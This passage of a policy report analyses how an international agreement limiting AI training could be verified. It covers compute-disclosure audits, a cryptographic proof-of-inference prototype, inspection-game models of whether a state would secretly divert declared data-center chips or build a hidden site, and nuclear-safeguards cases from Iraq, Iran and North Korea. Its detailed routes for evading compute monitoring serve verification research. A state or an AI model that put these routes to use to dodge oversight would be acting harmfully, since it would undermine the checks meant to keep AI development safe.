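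The 30 projects would be drawn at random in proportion to their computing power, so the sampling formula applies. In the example where harmless research uses 11 percent of the company's computing power, suppose that one of those 11 points is really capabilities research under a false label. Thirty picks from the 11 points would include some of it about 94 percent of the time. Someone would still have to notice that the description was false, which takes judgment. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply. Their two biggest worries are wrong labels and computing power that a company uses outside its own log.

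Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on AI research depends on disclosures of this kind, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Forbidden work could also go unnoticed if it were missing from the log.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error in a company's disclosure to about 6 percent even under those conditions. This figure is not the probability of catching a cheater. It rests on argument, and no auditor has tried the method on a company that was trying to deceive it.

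Their summary gives the 6 percent without stating what it is a percentage of, and the answer matters a great deal for a cap on training:

- If it means 6 percent of all the computing, a fleet of a million chips could hide 60,000. They would pass the cap in about 55 days.
- If it means 6 percent of the capabilities research, and that research uses 20 percent of the fleet, only 12,000 chips could go astray. They would need about nine months.

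The first reading seems more natural, because the disclosure covers everything the company runs. On that reading, the entire 5 percent diversion would fit within the error. An error of this size may be acceptable for Dean and Larsen's goal of cutting capabilities research from about two thirds of a company's computing to a fifth or less. A cap on single training runs tolerates much less error, because one run needs only a small share of a large fleet.

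They also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail. They have a friendlier setting in mind, in which a company opens its records to an auditor and may face legal penalties for lying. A government that cheats through its own companies would control both the records and the penalties.

### Proofs instead of recomputation

Recomputation requires the operator to load its model, often its most valuable secret, into machines that a rival helped to build. A cryptographic proof would avoid this. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the weights and later produces, for any given answer, a short mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint generated it. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing about the weights.

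Until recently these proofs were far too slow to be practical. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best systems were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, researchers at Anthropic and several universities released FlashProve, a much faster prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a possible tool for checking limits on the pace of AI development.

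FlashProve was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 proved about 110 tokens per second, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from this model, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds when it works on many requests at once.

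Even so, proving an answer takes far more computing than writing it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per chip across the test runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, compared with standard software serving the same model on eight H100s. If half of the million declared chips answered customers, proving every answer would take 36 to 47 million more chips, when the world had about 20 million.

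A verifier can only use such proofs on a sample of requests, but that is enough. Proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 47 minutes. Checking each proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, so checking all 300 would take under an hour and a half. An operator that set aside 1 percent of its inference chips for proofs could prove roughly one request in 7,200 to 9,400. For a service with 100 million requests a day, that is more than 10,000 proofs a day, well above the number listed in the table of sample sizes for a false share of 0.1 percent.

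The prototype works on past requests in batches, so the verifier can choose its sample after the operator has committed to the log. Its main technical limit is that a request can have no more than 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Much commercial work now involves far longer inputs, such as whole programs or long documents, and the prototype can't yet prove that work.

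The software also needs checking. The team proved its key security properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The part of the software that produces proofs has not been formally verified. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress".

A proof of inference can establish that a declared model wrote a logged answer but, like recomputation, it cannot establish that the chips did nothing else that day. According to Razzaq, one use Anthropic has in mind is for regulators to confirm that hardware serves inference. That would work only if the proven answers accounted for nearly all of the hardware's time, so the problem of idle and unexplained capacity remains.

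### What exists today

No one has run the complete procedure on a working data center. Its parts are at very different stages:

| Part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hashing and signing log entries | Exists, as ordinary software |
| Records of who used which chips | Exist for billing, without the detail that recomputation needs |
| Network taps | Components exist; a version for rival states is only a design |
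| Recomputing inference | Prototypes, with about 1 percent mismatch |
| Sealed room for recomputation | Proposed |
| Sensors that confirm a chip is idle | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Proofs of inference | Prototype, 72 to 94 times the cost of inference, short requests only |
| Audited compute disclosures | Proposed; published totals are much coarser |
| A limit on unexplained capacity of about 1 percent | Proposed, with no published test |

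Money and time could advance several of these. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data center and starting verification research programs at two government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that measures such as much stricter recomputation might take around a year to put in place. It aims to cut the room for hidden data in a server's output to below 0.01 percent, which would probably make training infeasible with today's algorithms.

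Until then, an agreement would have to manage without compute accounting. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a blogger who stresses that he is not an expert, concludes that states agreeing to a pause now would probably have to close their data centers and check on each other with inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would later allow the data centers to switch back on.

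## Which route would a rational cheater choose?

With today's verification tools, a determined state could take either route. To choose between building a hidden site and diverting a declared data center, its leaders would weigh the value of each against its chance of failure and the consequences of failure.

### The same 50,000 chips on each route

In the table, each route has 50,000 H100-equivalents running at 35 percent of peak speed, and the hidden site is assumed to take two years to build. The other figures come from the earlier estimates for each route.

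| | Hidden data center | Diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first model passes 10²⁶ FLOP | About 26 months | About 2 months |
| Computation two years after the decision | None | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Chips missing from the records | 50,000 | None |
| Main cost | $1.5 billion for chips, plus the building | $330 million in lost revenue for one run |
| People who know | About 1,000 over three years | About 300 during the run, who still know afterwards |
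| Evidence left behind | A building, a substation, cooling for 70 MW, chips with serial numbers | Power readings, usage logs and records of network traffic, if the verifier collects them |
| Stopping | The chips stop at once, but the site remains | The chips go back to serving customers |
| Denial | Hard, because the state never reported the building | Easier, because the state can dispute what the chips were computing |

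Diversion looks better in nearly every row of the table. Even after four years it is ahead by a factor of two, with 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP against 1.1 × 10²⁷ for a hidden site. The table doesn't show the hidden site's advantage, which is that the verifier doesn't know where to look.

A state that started building two years before it signed would close most of the gap, but it would need 50,000 chips that nobody has counted. Koopmanschap and Barten can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would fill 20 sites of this size if one state held them all. They think hiding a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but don't rule it out.

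### When cheating pays

Let *V* be what a state gains if it cheats and nobody notices, *L* what it loses if the verifier catches it, and *P* the chance that the verifier does. Keeping the agreement counts as zero. The cheater then expects to gain

(1 − *P*) × *V* − *P* × *L*

which is positive only if

*P* < *V* / (*V* + *L*)

If *L* is 1 and a successful diversion is also worth 1, the verifier deters diversion by catching more than 50 percent of attempts. The hidden project might be worth only 0.5, because its model comes two years later and is trained with less computation. A detection rate above 33 percent would then be enough to deter it, since a cheater with less to gain will accept less risk.

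This threshold is one of the simplest results in the theory of inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector who checks that someone keeps to a rule and an inspectee who may want to break it. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the first serious work on these games dates from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of treaty inspections. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding an inspection scheme that leads the inspectee to obey, assuming that any violation would be carefully planned.

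Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket gains the fare *f* if no inspector comes by and loses *b* − *f* if one does, where *b* is the fine, so the threshold is *f*/*b*. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, checking one passenger in twenty is enough. Munich's inspectors checked passengers at about the frequency this formula gives, and in theory the fines should have covered the cost of inspection. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognize the inspectors.

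Predictable inspections would cause the same trouble in a treaty. If inspectors visited a declared data center once a quarter on fixed dates, the gaps between visits would be about 91 days, long enough for the 66-day diverted run. The classic treatment of this problem is Melvin Dresher's 1962 game. As *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the inspectee can count the visits and choose when to cheat. If the inspector can commit to a random plan in advance, the inspectee complies as long as any inspections remain.

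False alarms weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less attractive. If an honest state faces a false alarm with probability α, and each one costs it *F*, the threshold rises to

(*V* + α*F*) / (*V* + *L*)

With a 50 percent chance of a false alarm that lowers the state's payoff by 0.2, the verifier has to catch 55 percent of diversions instead of 50. False alarms lower the inspector's payoff too, so an inspector who expects compliance is tempted to stop checking, which gives the state a reason to cheat. Avenhaus's remedy, called inspector leadership, is for the inspector to announce its checks credibly beforehand and carry them out even though it expects to find nothing.

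### Closing one route sends the cheater to the other

A state with several ways to cheat will compare them. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) treats every illegal way of acquiring a weapon as a path, and the paths together as the state's possible strategies against the inspectors. Diversion and a hidden data center are two such paths. If *D* is the chance of catching a diversion and *H* the chance of catching a hidden site, the values above give expected gains of

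- diversion: 1 − 2*D*
- hidden site: 0.5 − 1.5*H*

The cheater chooses the route with the larger payoff, and complies if both payoffs are negative. It prefers diversion to building a hidden data center when *D* is less than 0.25 + 0.75*H*.

| Monitoring | *D* | *H* | Gain from diversion | Gain from hidden site | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None inside declared data centers | 10% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Diversion |
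| Partial on both routes | 35% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Diversion |
| Partial, slightly tighter inside | 45% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 | Hidden site |
| Strong inside | 90% | 20% | −0.80 | 0.20 | Hidden site |
| Strong inside, better search for hidden sites | 90% | 40% | −0.80 | −0.10 | Comply |

With no sensors or recomputation at declared sites, the verifier can detect diversion only through a spy or a talkative employee, and the table puts the chance of that at 10 percent. When *D* is below 25 percent, diversion is the better choice even if the verifier has no chance of finding a hidden site, so the cheater has no reason to build one. Searching for hidden sites would then make no difference.

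**Strong monitoring inside.** AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work beside the staff, question them and examine the hardware could make it extremely difficult to train a model unnoticed. That may be right for a company overseen by an independent regulator. For a state that cheats through its own firms, strong monitoring would also need sensors and compute accounting that nobody has yet run on a working data center. With such a system in place, the state builds a hidden site if *H* is 20 percent and gives up if *H* is 40 percent.

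**Partial monitoring of both.** A verifier could probably manage this in the first years of an agreement. The cheater still gains in both of the partial rows. Raising detection inside the declared sites from 10 to 35 percent cuts its best available gain from 0.80 to 0.30. Raising detection from 35 to 45 percent cuts the gain only to 0.20, because the cheater switches from diverting declared data centers to building hidden ones. Better monitoring inside the declared sites would not reduce the gain any further.

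The first partial row illustrates the exception that Baker and colleagues allow to their weakest-check rule. The state diverts chips at 35 percent risk, although a hidden site would carry only 20 percent, because the model it gets from diversion is worth twice as much.

### What does detection cost?

For simplicity, *L* was set at 1 for both routes, but the table of the two routes suggests that the verifier can prove a hidden site more easily than a diversion. If a state could avoid half the penalty for diversion by denying it, *L* would be 0.5 and the verifier would have to catch 67 percent of attempts. If the discovery of an unreported building full of chips raised the penalty to 1.5, the verifier would have to catch only 25 percent of hidden projects. Deniability therefore favors diversion even when the chances of detection are equal.

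Part of the penalty is the loss of the agreement itself. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out a game in which two countries pause AI development and each can secretly resume. If one catches the other in time, it resumes too, and both are back in a race. In the worked example the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and a race 1.0. The cheater can therefore gain 0.7 and lose 1.5, and the threshold is

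0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32 percent

Of the 1.5 at stake, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. A government that doubts the risk and doesn't mind the expense has much less to lose. If a race is no worse for it than the agreement, *L* is zero and only certain detection would stop it from cheating.

The threat to resume racing also has to be believable. Gan repeated the exercise with risks taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, in which a race that starts right away carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the country that discovers the cheating would rather stay paused than join a race, so its threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After about six months of safety research during the pause, the risk of racing falls enough to make the threat credible. The states most afraid of AI may therefore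 be the least able to threaten a return to racing. Other penalties, such as sanctions or sabotage, would provide some deterrence, but the model leaves them out.

Deterrence is also a weaker goal than prevention. At Gan's threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By the same formulas, holding that rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring. The 32 percent chance of failure is enough to deter cheating only if the other government calculates as the model assumes.

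### Moving declared chips

A state with no uncounted chips could move 50,000 declared ones to a hidden building. It would still wait two years for the building, so the project is again worth about 0.5, and the verifier now has two chances to notice. If *C* is the chance that inspectors find chips missing at the declared site, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *H*)

With *H* at 20 percent, the total passes the 33 percent threshold once *C* is above about 17 percent. If 5 percent of a million-chip fleet has been removed, four truly random picks from the registry have a 19 percent chance of including a missing chip, which is enough to make removing chips not worth the risk. Thirty picks would bring the total to 83 percent.

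Real inspections would be messier than four picks from a list, because chips can be in warehouses, in transit, or in rooms that supposedly contain none. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes inspecting whatever leaves a data center, backed by video surveillance. It also proposes a minimum time that every site must hold a chip, so that managers can't always claim to have shipped out the chips inspectors want to see. If chips were counted this way, removing them from declared data centers would appeal only to a state that has no other source of chips and faces strong monitoring of what its declared chips compute.

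### Doing both at once

A state could divert chips for a quick first model and build a hidden site for later. Suppose the two gains add up to 1.5, while discovery of either project ruins both and brings a loss of 1. Adding a hidden site to a diversion is then worthwhile only if *H* is below 20 percent. This is stricter than the 33 percent limit for a hidden site alone, because discovery would also wipe out the diversion's gain. Adding a diversion to a hidden site is worthwhile only if *D* is below 40 percent.

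Using both routes therefore makes sense against a weak verifier. If each route carries a 10 percent risk, the combination is worth about 1.03 and diversion alone 0.80. In the partial-monitoring case, with risks of 35 and 20 percent, the combination and diversion alone are both worth 0.30. A second forbidden model is probably worth less than the first, so these figures probably overstate the combination's value.

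### Open breakout

In an open breakout the verifier knows at once, so a threshold for the chance of detection is not useful. The state gains only if it can get something valuable before other governments respond. A million chips working as one machine would pass the cap in a little over three days, while a single site of 100,000 chips would need 33 days.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares types of agreement by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the renewed race. An agreement is more stable when defecting improves that chance less, and when the agreement gives more protection against catastrophe, since a defector loses that protection.

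An agreement that allows large numbers of chips for inference does badly on this measure. Larsen relays a criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls such chips "dry tinder" because a state could quickly redirect them to AI research if the rules broke down. Larsen replies that a version of the plan could limit the chips themselves more than the research. In the scenario by Larsen and fellow forecasters, governments also deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that suggests a state that broke out would risk losing the chips it needs.

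In Gan's example, both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a cheater that starts later catches up faster. The country that begins six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch its paused rival if it cheated at the start, but only 8.6 months if it waited one year and 5.7 if it waited two. The visible gap between their best models stays the same throughout. The example assumes that the cheater resumes its whole normal research program, which fits diversion or breakout better than a small hidden site. On these numbers, both routes become more tempting with every year the agreement lasts.

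A state caught diverting can also break out by expelling the inspectors and finishing the run with all its chips, so detection is less of a setback than in the model. The best response for other governments depends on how far the run had progressed, which they may not know.

### A cheater in a hurry

The model leaves out the timing of detection, which matters a great deal. A verifier who discovers a diversion on day 40 stops the run before it produces a finished AI model. One who discovers it on day 100 can punish the state, but the state already has the AI model and can copy it. Game theorists use the term "critical time" for the longest delay in detection that still meets the goals of the agreement. *Timely inspection and deterrence* builds it into an inspection game.

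If every detection comes too late to prevent the gain, the cheater's expected payoff is *V* − *P* × *L*, and deterrence requires *P* to exceed *V*/*L*. The threshold rises from 33 to 50 percent for the hidden project and from 50 to 100 percent for the diversion. With diversion, even certain punishment would leave the state no worse off than if it had complied.

Gan makes a harsher assumption, that a late finding costs the cheater nothing, and has findings arrive at random at a steady average rate. Applied to the two routes, this shows how much faster the verifier has to be inside declared data centers:

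- *Diversion.* A 50 percent chance of detection within 66 days takes a rate at which the average cheater would last about three months.
- *Hidden site.* A 33 percent chance within 26 months takes a rate at which the average cheater would last more than five years.

The verifier has to work about 20 times as fast against diversion as against hidden construction. This difference is much of the reason long construction times reassure the verifier.

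The value of the hidden project also depends on how quickly a forbidden model loses value with delay. Valuing the project at half of a diversion assumes that the model loses half its value every two years. If the model loses half its value every year, the hidden project is worth 0.25, and a 20 percent chance of detection deters it. If the model loses half every six months, a 6 percent chance is enough. A government in a hurry would therefore divert chips or break out, and would hardly consider building a hidden data center.

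A complete pause has the opposite effect, because delay matters less to a cheater the more an agreement slows its rivals. When every rival has stopped, a model that arrives two years late is still ahead of all the others, so the hidden project might be worth nearly 1 and the threshold would be close to 50 percent.

### Insiders who talk

Insiders can expose either route. The earlier leak formulas can be combined with these payoffs to estimate how loyal insiders would have to be for cheating to be worthwhile. The estimate assumes that insiders are the only source of detection, that each has the same yearly chance of talking, and that the state keeps any model it finished before being caught.

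Building a hidden site with 1,000 insiders over three years is worthwhile only if each insider has less than about a 1 in 6,700 chance of talking per year. Diversion, with 300 insiders during the run and the year after it, is worthwhile if that chance is less than about 1 in 230. Leaks would deter both routes equally only if commercial employees were nearly 30 times as likely to talk as the handpicked staff of a secret site. That is possible, but nobody has data on it.

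The calculation assumes that insiders leak independently of one another. In practice, a purge, a defection or a generous reward for whistleblowers could lead many of them to talk in the same month. The state would also tell fewer people for fear of leaks, which would slow the work.

### Odds that nobody knows

A cheater acts on its beliefs about detection, which may be badly wrong. If its leaders think the chance of discovery could be anything from 0 to 80 percent, they act in the model as if it were 40 percent, the average. Real leaders may be more averse to losses than the model assumes. If they weigh a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain, *L* becomes 2, and the thresholds fall to 33 percent for diversion and 20 percent for a hidden site. The thresholds would be higher for leaders who are reckless or expect to lose power anyway.

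A secret ability to detect cheating therefore catches cheaters but doesn't deter them. A system that finds 90 percent of diversions won't deter a state that believes it finds 30 percent. States can see the inspectors and power meters at their declared sites, but they can only guess what a rival's intelligence agencies know about hidden sites. Their estimate of *H* is therefore likely to be vaguer than their estimate of the chance of being caught at a declared site.

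A verifier can also deliberately keep states uncertain about where it will inspect. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyzes an inspector with limited resources and two states to watch. If each extra inspection adds more to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector does best to concentrate on one state chosen at random, because neither state knows which was chosen. If each extra inspection adds less, the inspector does better to spread its effort across both. This might also apply to two routes within one country, although the study doesn't cover that case.

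### Which numbers carry weight

The physical inputs are estimates with some evidence behind them, while the inputs that decide the outcome are mostly assumptions.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the hidden site | 70 MW | Estimate from chip specifications |
| Price of a chip | $30,000 | Estimate from recorded purchases |
| Speed of the chips | 35% of peak | Assumption; one documented run managed about 14% |
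| Construction time | 2 years | Assumption, based on ordinary data centers |
| People who know | 1,000 and 300 | Assumption |
| Chance of catching a diversion | 10–90% | Assumption; laboratory tests cover only small numbers of chips |
| Chance of catching a hidden site | 20–40% | Assumption, with no test behind it |
| Gains and losses | 1, 0.5 and 1 | Assumption |

The power figure agrees with Scher and Thiergart, who put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. They also cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a site built two years later with the newest chips could need less than half the power for the same computing capacity. That would lower *H* for a state that could still get new chips without being detected through the registry.

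Gan's payoffs are no better supported than the ones used here, since the paper states that no evidence guides the values it assigns to survival and strategic control. The similar thresholds in the two models, 32 and 33 percent, are therefore a coincidence of the chosen numbers and do not confirm each other.

Some of the reasoning survives without exact values. Whenever a diversion is worth more than a hidden project, there is a level of detection inside declared data centers below which the state will always divert. With equal penalties it is

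(*V* of diversion − *V* of hidden site) / (*V* of diversion + *L*)

or 25 percent in the example. If the hidden project were worth only 0.25, it would be about 38 percent. But if the state had started building before it signed, and both projects were worth 1, it would be zero. The cheater would then simply take whichever route the verifier watched less closely, as Baker and colleagues assume.

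## What did states do when they faced the same choice with nuclear material?

Governments have already faced a version of this choice. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons promised never to build any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear industry. A few cheated. There are too few cases for statistics, but they show how governments acted when they had real secrets to keep and real penalties to fear, whereas the gains and detection rates used so far in this report are mostly assumptions.

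A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosion, from 0.7 percent in nature to around 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and reprocessing chemically separates it from the used fuel. Getting the material is harder than designing and assembling the bomb, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Inspectors therefore track the material, much as an AI verifier would track chips.

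### Three routes to a bomb's worth of material

The IAEA glossary of inspection terms lists three things that inspectors look for in a state that has put its whole nuclear industry under safeguards, as the agency calls its checks:

- *Diversion of declared material.* The state takes uranium or plutonium that it has reported and uses it for a weapon.
- *Misuse of a declared plant.* The state reports the plant but not everything it does there. It might, for instance, put unreported uranium into an inspected reactor to make plutonium that nobody has counted.
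- *Undeclared material or plants.* The state builds a facility and never reports it.

The nuclear term "diversion" doesn't quite fit chips. Uranium that goes into a bomb is gone from the stockpile, but a chip used to train a forbidden model stays in its rack and can serve customers again the next day. Secretly training a model in a declared data center is therefore closer to what nuclear inspectors call misuse, while removing chips from one is closer to what they call diversion. A hidden data center corresponds to an undeclared nuclear facility.

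A state can also combine the routes. In one of the glossary's examples, it secretly reprocesses declared used fuel at a declared plant, then turns the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site.

### How inspectors rank the routes

The IAEA calls such a sequence an acquisition path and analyzes the possible paths for each state separately. Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*, describe four steps:

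1. Gather information about the state's past, present and planned nuclear facilities.
2. Draw every technically plausible path from there to weapon material.
3. Judge whether the state has the skills and equipment for each step on each path.
4. Estimate how long each path would take.

The analysts do not consider whether the state wants a bomb. They set a goal of detecting each step, then decide which steps deserve the most attention. According to the IAEA (2014), the priorities depend on what the state technically can do, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, whether inspectors can do anything effective about the step, and how many paths include it. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns the analysis into a minimum schedule of inspections.

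The paths to cheating share a step in AI as well. A hidden data center needs an unreported building with tens of megawatts of power, whether the state fills it with smuggled chips or with chips removed from declared sites. A check that finds such buildings therefore covers both paths, while counting the chips in declared data centers would reveal only that chips had been removed.

Inspectors should notice if a "significant quantity" of nuclear material is missing, which is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one bomb. How soon they should notice is called the timeliness goal, and it depends on how quickly the state could turn the material into bomb parts.

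| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

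The rules also require a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detection, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

Critics think the quantities are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates that a skilled team could build a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, with 3 kg of plutonium. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, adds that the agency can't afford to meet its timeliness goals at every facility.

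An AI verifier could also define a significant quantity, such as the 79 million chip-hours used in the 66-day run. A state could reach the same total by running 9,000 H100-equivalents for a year.

### Iraq tried all three

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty early and bought a research reactor from France in 1976. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, convinced that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Albright (1997) reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraq then decided to enrich uranium in complete secrecy. The head of the program later told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack. Albright based this account on Iraqi documents, interviews and his own work with the inspectors.

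Iraq chose a method that used large magnets to separate the two kinds of uranium. It was expensive and inefficient, but the open literature described it well, and export controls did not cover the main equipment. Iraq eventually tried at least five enrichment methods and spent more than $1 billion. By 1991 the magnets had produced about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and almost no highly enriched uranium. Iraq was still at least a year from having its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium.

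Iraq also had highly enriched uranium under safeguards, in the fuel for its research reactors. In mid-August 1990, two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, its leaders ordered the nuclear program to take that fuel and build a bomb within six months. The work was several months behind schedule when the bombing campaign stopped it in January 1991. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the fuel would have been enough for one or two weapons, while the enrichment plants would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s.

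Iraq's choices fit the model of a rational cheater quite well. It built hidden plants when it had time and turned to declared material when it was in a hurry. The hidden route would have taken more than ten years from the decision to the first bomb's worth of uranium, compared with a planned six months for the declared fuel, a ratio of at least 20 to 1. The ratio for the data centers compared earlier is about 12 to 1, or 26 months to 66 days.

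Iraqi scientists secretly reprocessed fuel three times in a laboratory at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear center, and recovered about five grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity.

Inspectors had been visiting Tuwaitha for years, but they checked what Iraq had declared, and Iraq did most of the forbidden work elsewhere. According to the IAEA, the four declared facilities there took up barely more than a quarter of the site. Press reports had already raised suspicions about secret work.

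Iraq's hidden nuclear program came to light only because the country lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to reveal the whole program and gave inspectors the right to search for it. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of inspection reports, describes what followed. Iraq's first declaration listed little beyond what inspectors already knew. Its officials had stripped the enrichment equipment from the plants, buried some of it and moved some around in convoys. Inspectors who were refused entry to a military camp photographed one convoy leaving by the back gate. That autumn they seized documents proving that Iraq had been developing a weapon.

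Even then nobody outside Iraq, including the inspectors who had counted the safeguarded fuel, knew that Iraq had ordered its use. Iraq admitted this only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected in August 1995.

A hidden data center would also be hard to erase, as argued earlier, but Iraq's convoys suggest that a state expecting a visit could still remove the chips. Inspectors would then find an empty hall with an oversized power supply, which would be suspicious but would not prove that anyone had trained a forbidden model there.

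### Iran's plant inside a mountain

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that the plant, now known as Fordow, lay inside a mountain near the city of Qom and that Iran had been working on it in secret for years. American officials believed Iran wrote the letter because it had learned that their intelligence agencies knew about the plant.

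Iran had a declared enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exile group had exposed in 2002. By 2009 inspectors were measuring the uranium there and monitoring the plant with cameras. Making weapon-grade uranium at Natanz would have carried a high risk of discovery, and Israel or the United States could have bombed the plant. Fordow avoided both problems. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, compared with the roughly 50,000 planned for Natanz. Three thousand were far too few to supply a power reactor but enough to make about one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium a year.

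Iran said it built the plant as a backup in case Natanz was attacked. The plant's size counts against that explanation, but the fear of attack was real. Iraq had considered the same protection but, unlike Iran, did not build it. Its officials told the IAEA that they had studied putting reactors and other nuclear facilities underground, purely as a defense against air raids, and had given up because of the cost.

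Iran also denied breaking any rule, arguing that it had to report a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA held it to a later version of the rule, which requires a report as soon as a state decides to build. A state caught with an unfinished data center could also argue that its report was not yet due if the agreement did not say when the duty to report begins.

Even with an undeclared plant at Fordow, Iran needed uranium gas to enrich, which it would have had to take from declared stocks or produce at another secret plant. By contrast, a hidden data center that has its chips needs no further supply of anything the verifier counts. Iran's plans were still causing difficulty in 2025, when it intended to open another enrichment plant at Isfahan and the IAEA's reports did not give its location, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) noted.

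### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea's case began with a false report in 1992, when it first let inspectors in. It declared a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, but said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, and only about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and sampled the waste. Part of any plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several rounds of reprocessing between 1989 and 1991, and so probably more plutonium than North Korea had admitted.

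North Korea's reason for taking this route is fairly clear. Its reactor had been running for years before the inspectors arrived, so it had used fuel that nobody had counted. American satellite photographs then showed two places that looked like undeclared waste stores. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. According to the IAEA, its board declared in 1993 that it was essential to verify that North Korea's first report was both correct and complete.

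North Korea froze its plutonium work under a 1994 deal with the United States, with inspectors on site. In 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, which would have been a way around the freeze. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and reprocessed the 8,000 stored fuel rods that the inspectors had been monitoring. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

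That last step was an open breakout, and other governments knew about it at once. They had almost four years to respond before the test but did not prevent it. A state that broke out with a million AI chips could pass the cap in a few days.

### What exposed them

| Case | Route | Likely reason | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment, from 1981 | Undeclared plants | Israel had bombed the declared reactor | Searches after a lost war |
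| Iraq, reactor fuel, 1990 | Diversion | Needed a bomb within months | Admission after a defection, five years later |
| Iran, Fordow, before 2009 | Undeclared plant | Declared plant was watched and easy to bomb | Foreign intelligence agencies |
| North Korea, reprocessing, 1989–91 | False report about a declared plant | Had used fuel from before inspections | Samples that inspectors took |
| North Korea, fuel rods, 2003 | Open breakout | The 1994 deal had collapsed | Known immediately |

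Ordinary inspection exposed only one of these violations, North Korea's false report. Spies, a defector and a war exposed the others that states had tried to hide. This fits the earlier conclusion that people and intelligence agencies are the main threat to a hidden data center's secrecy.

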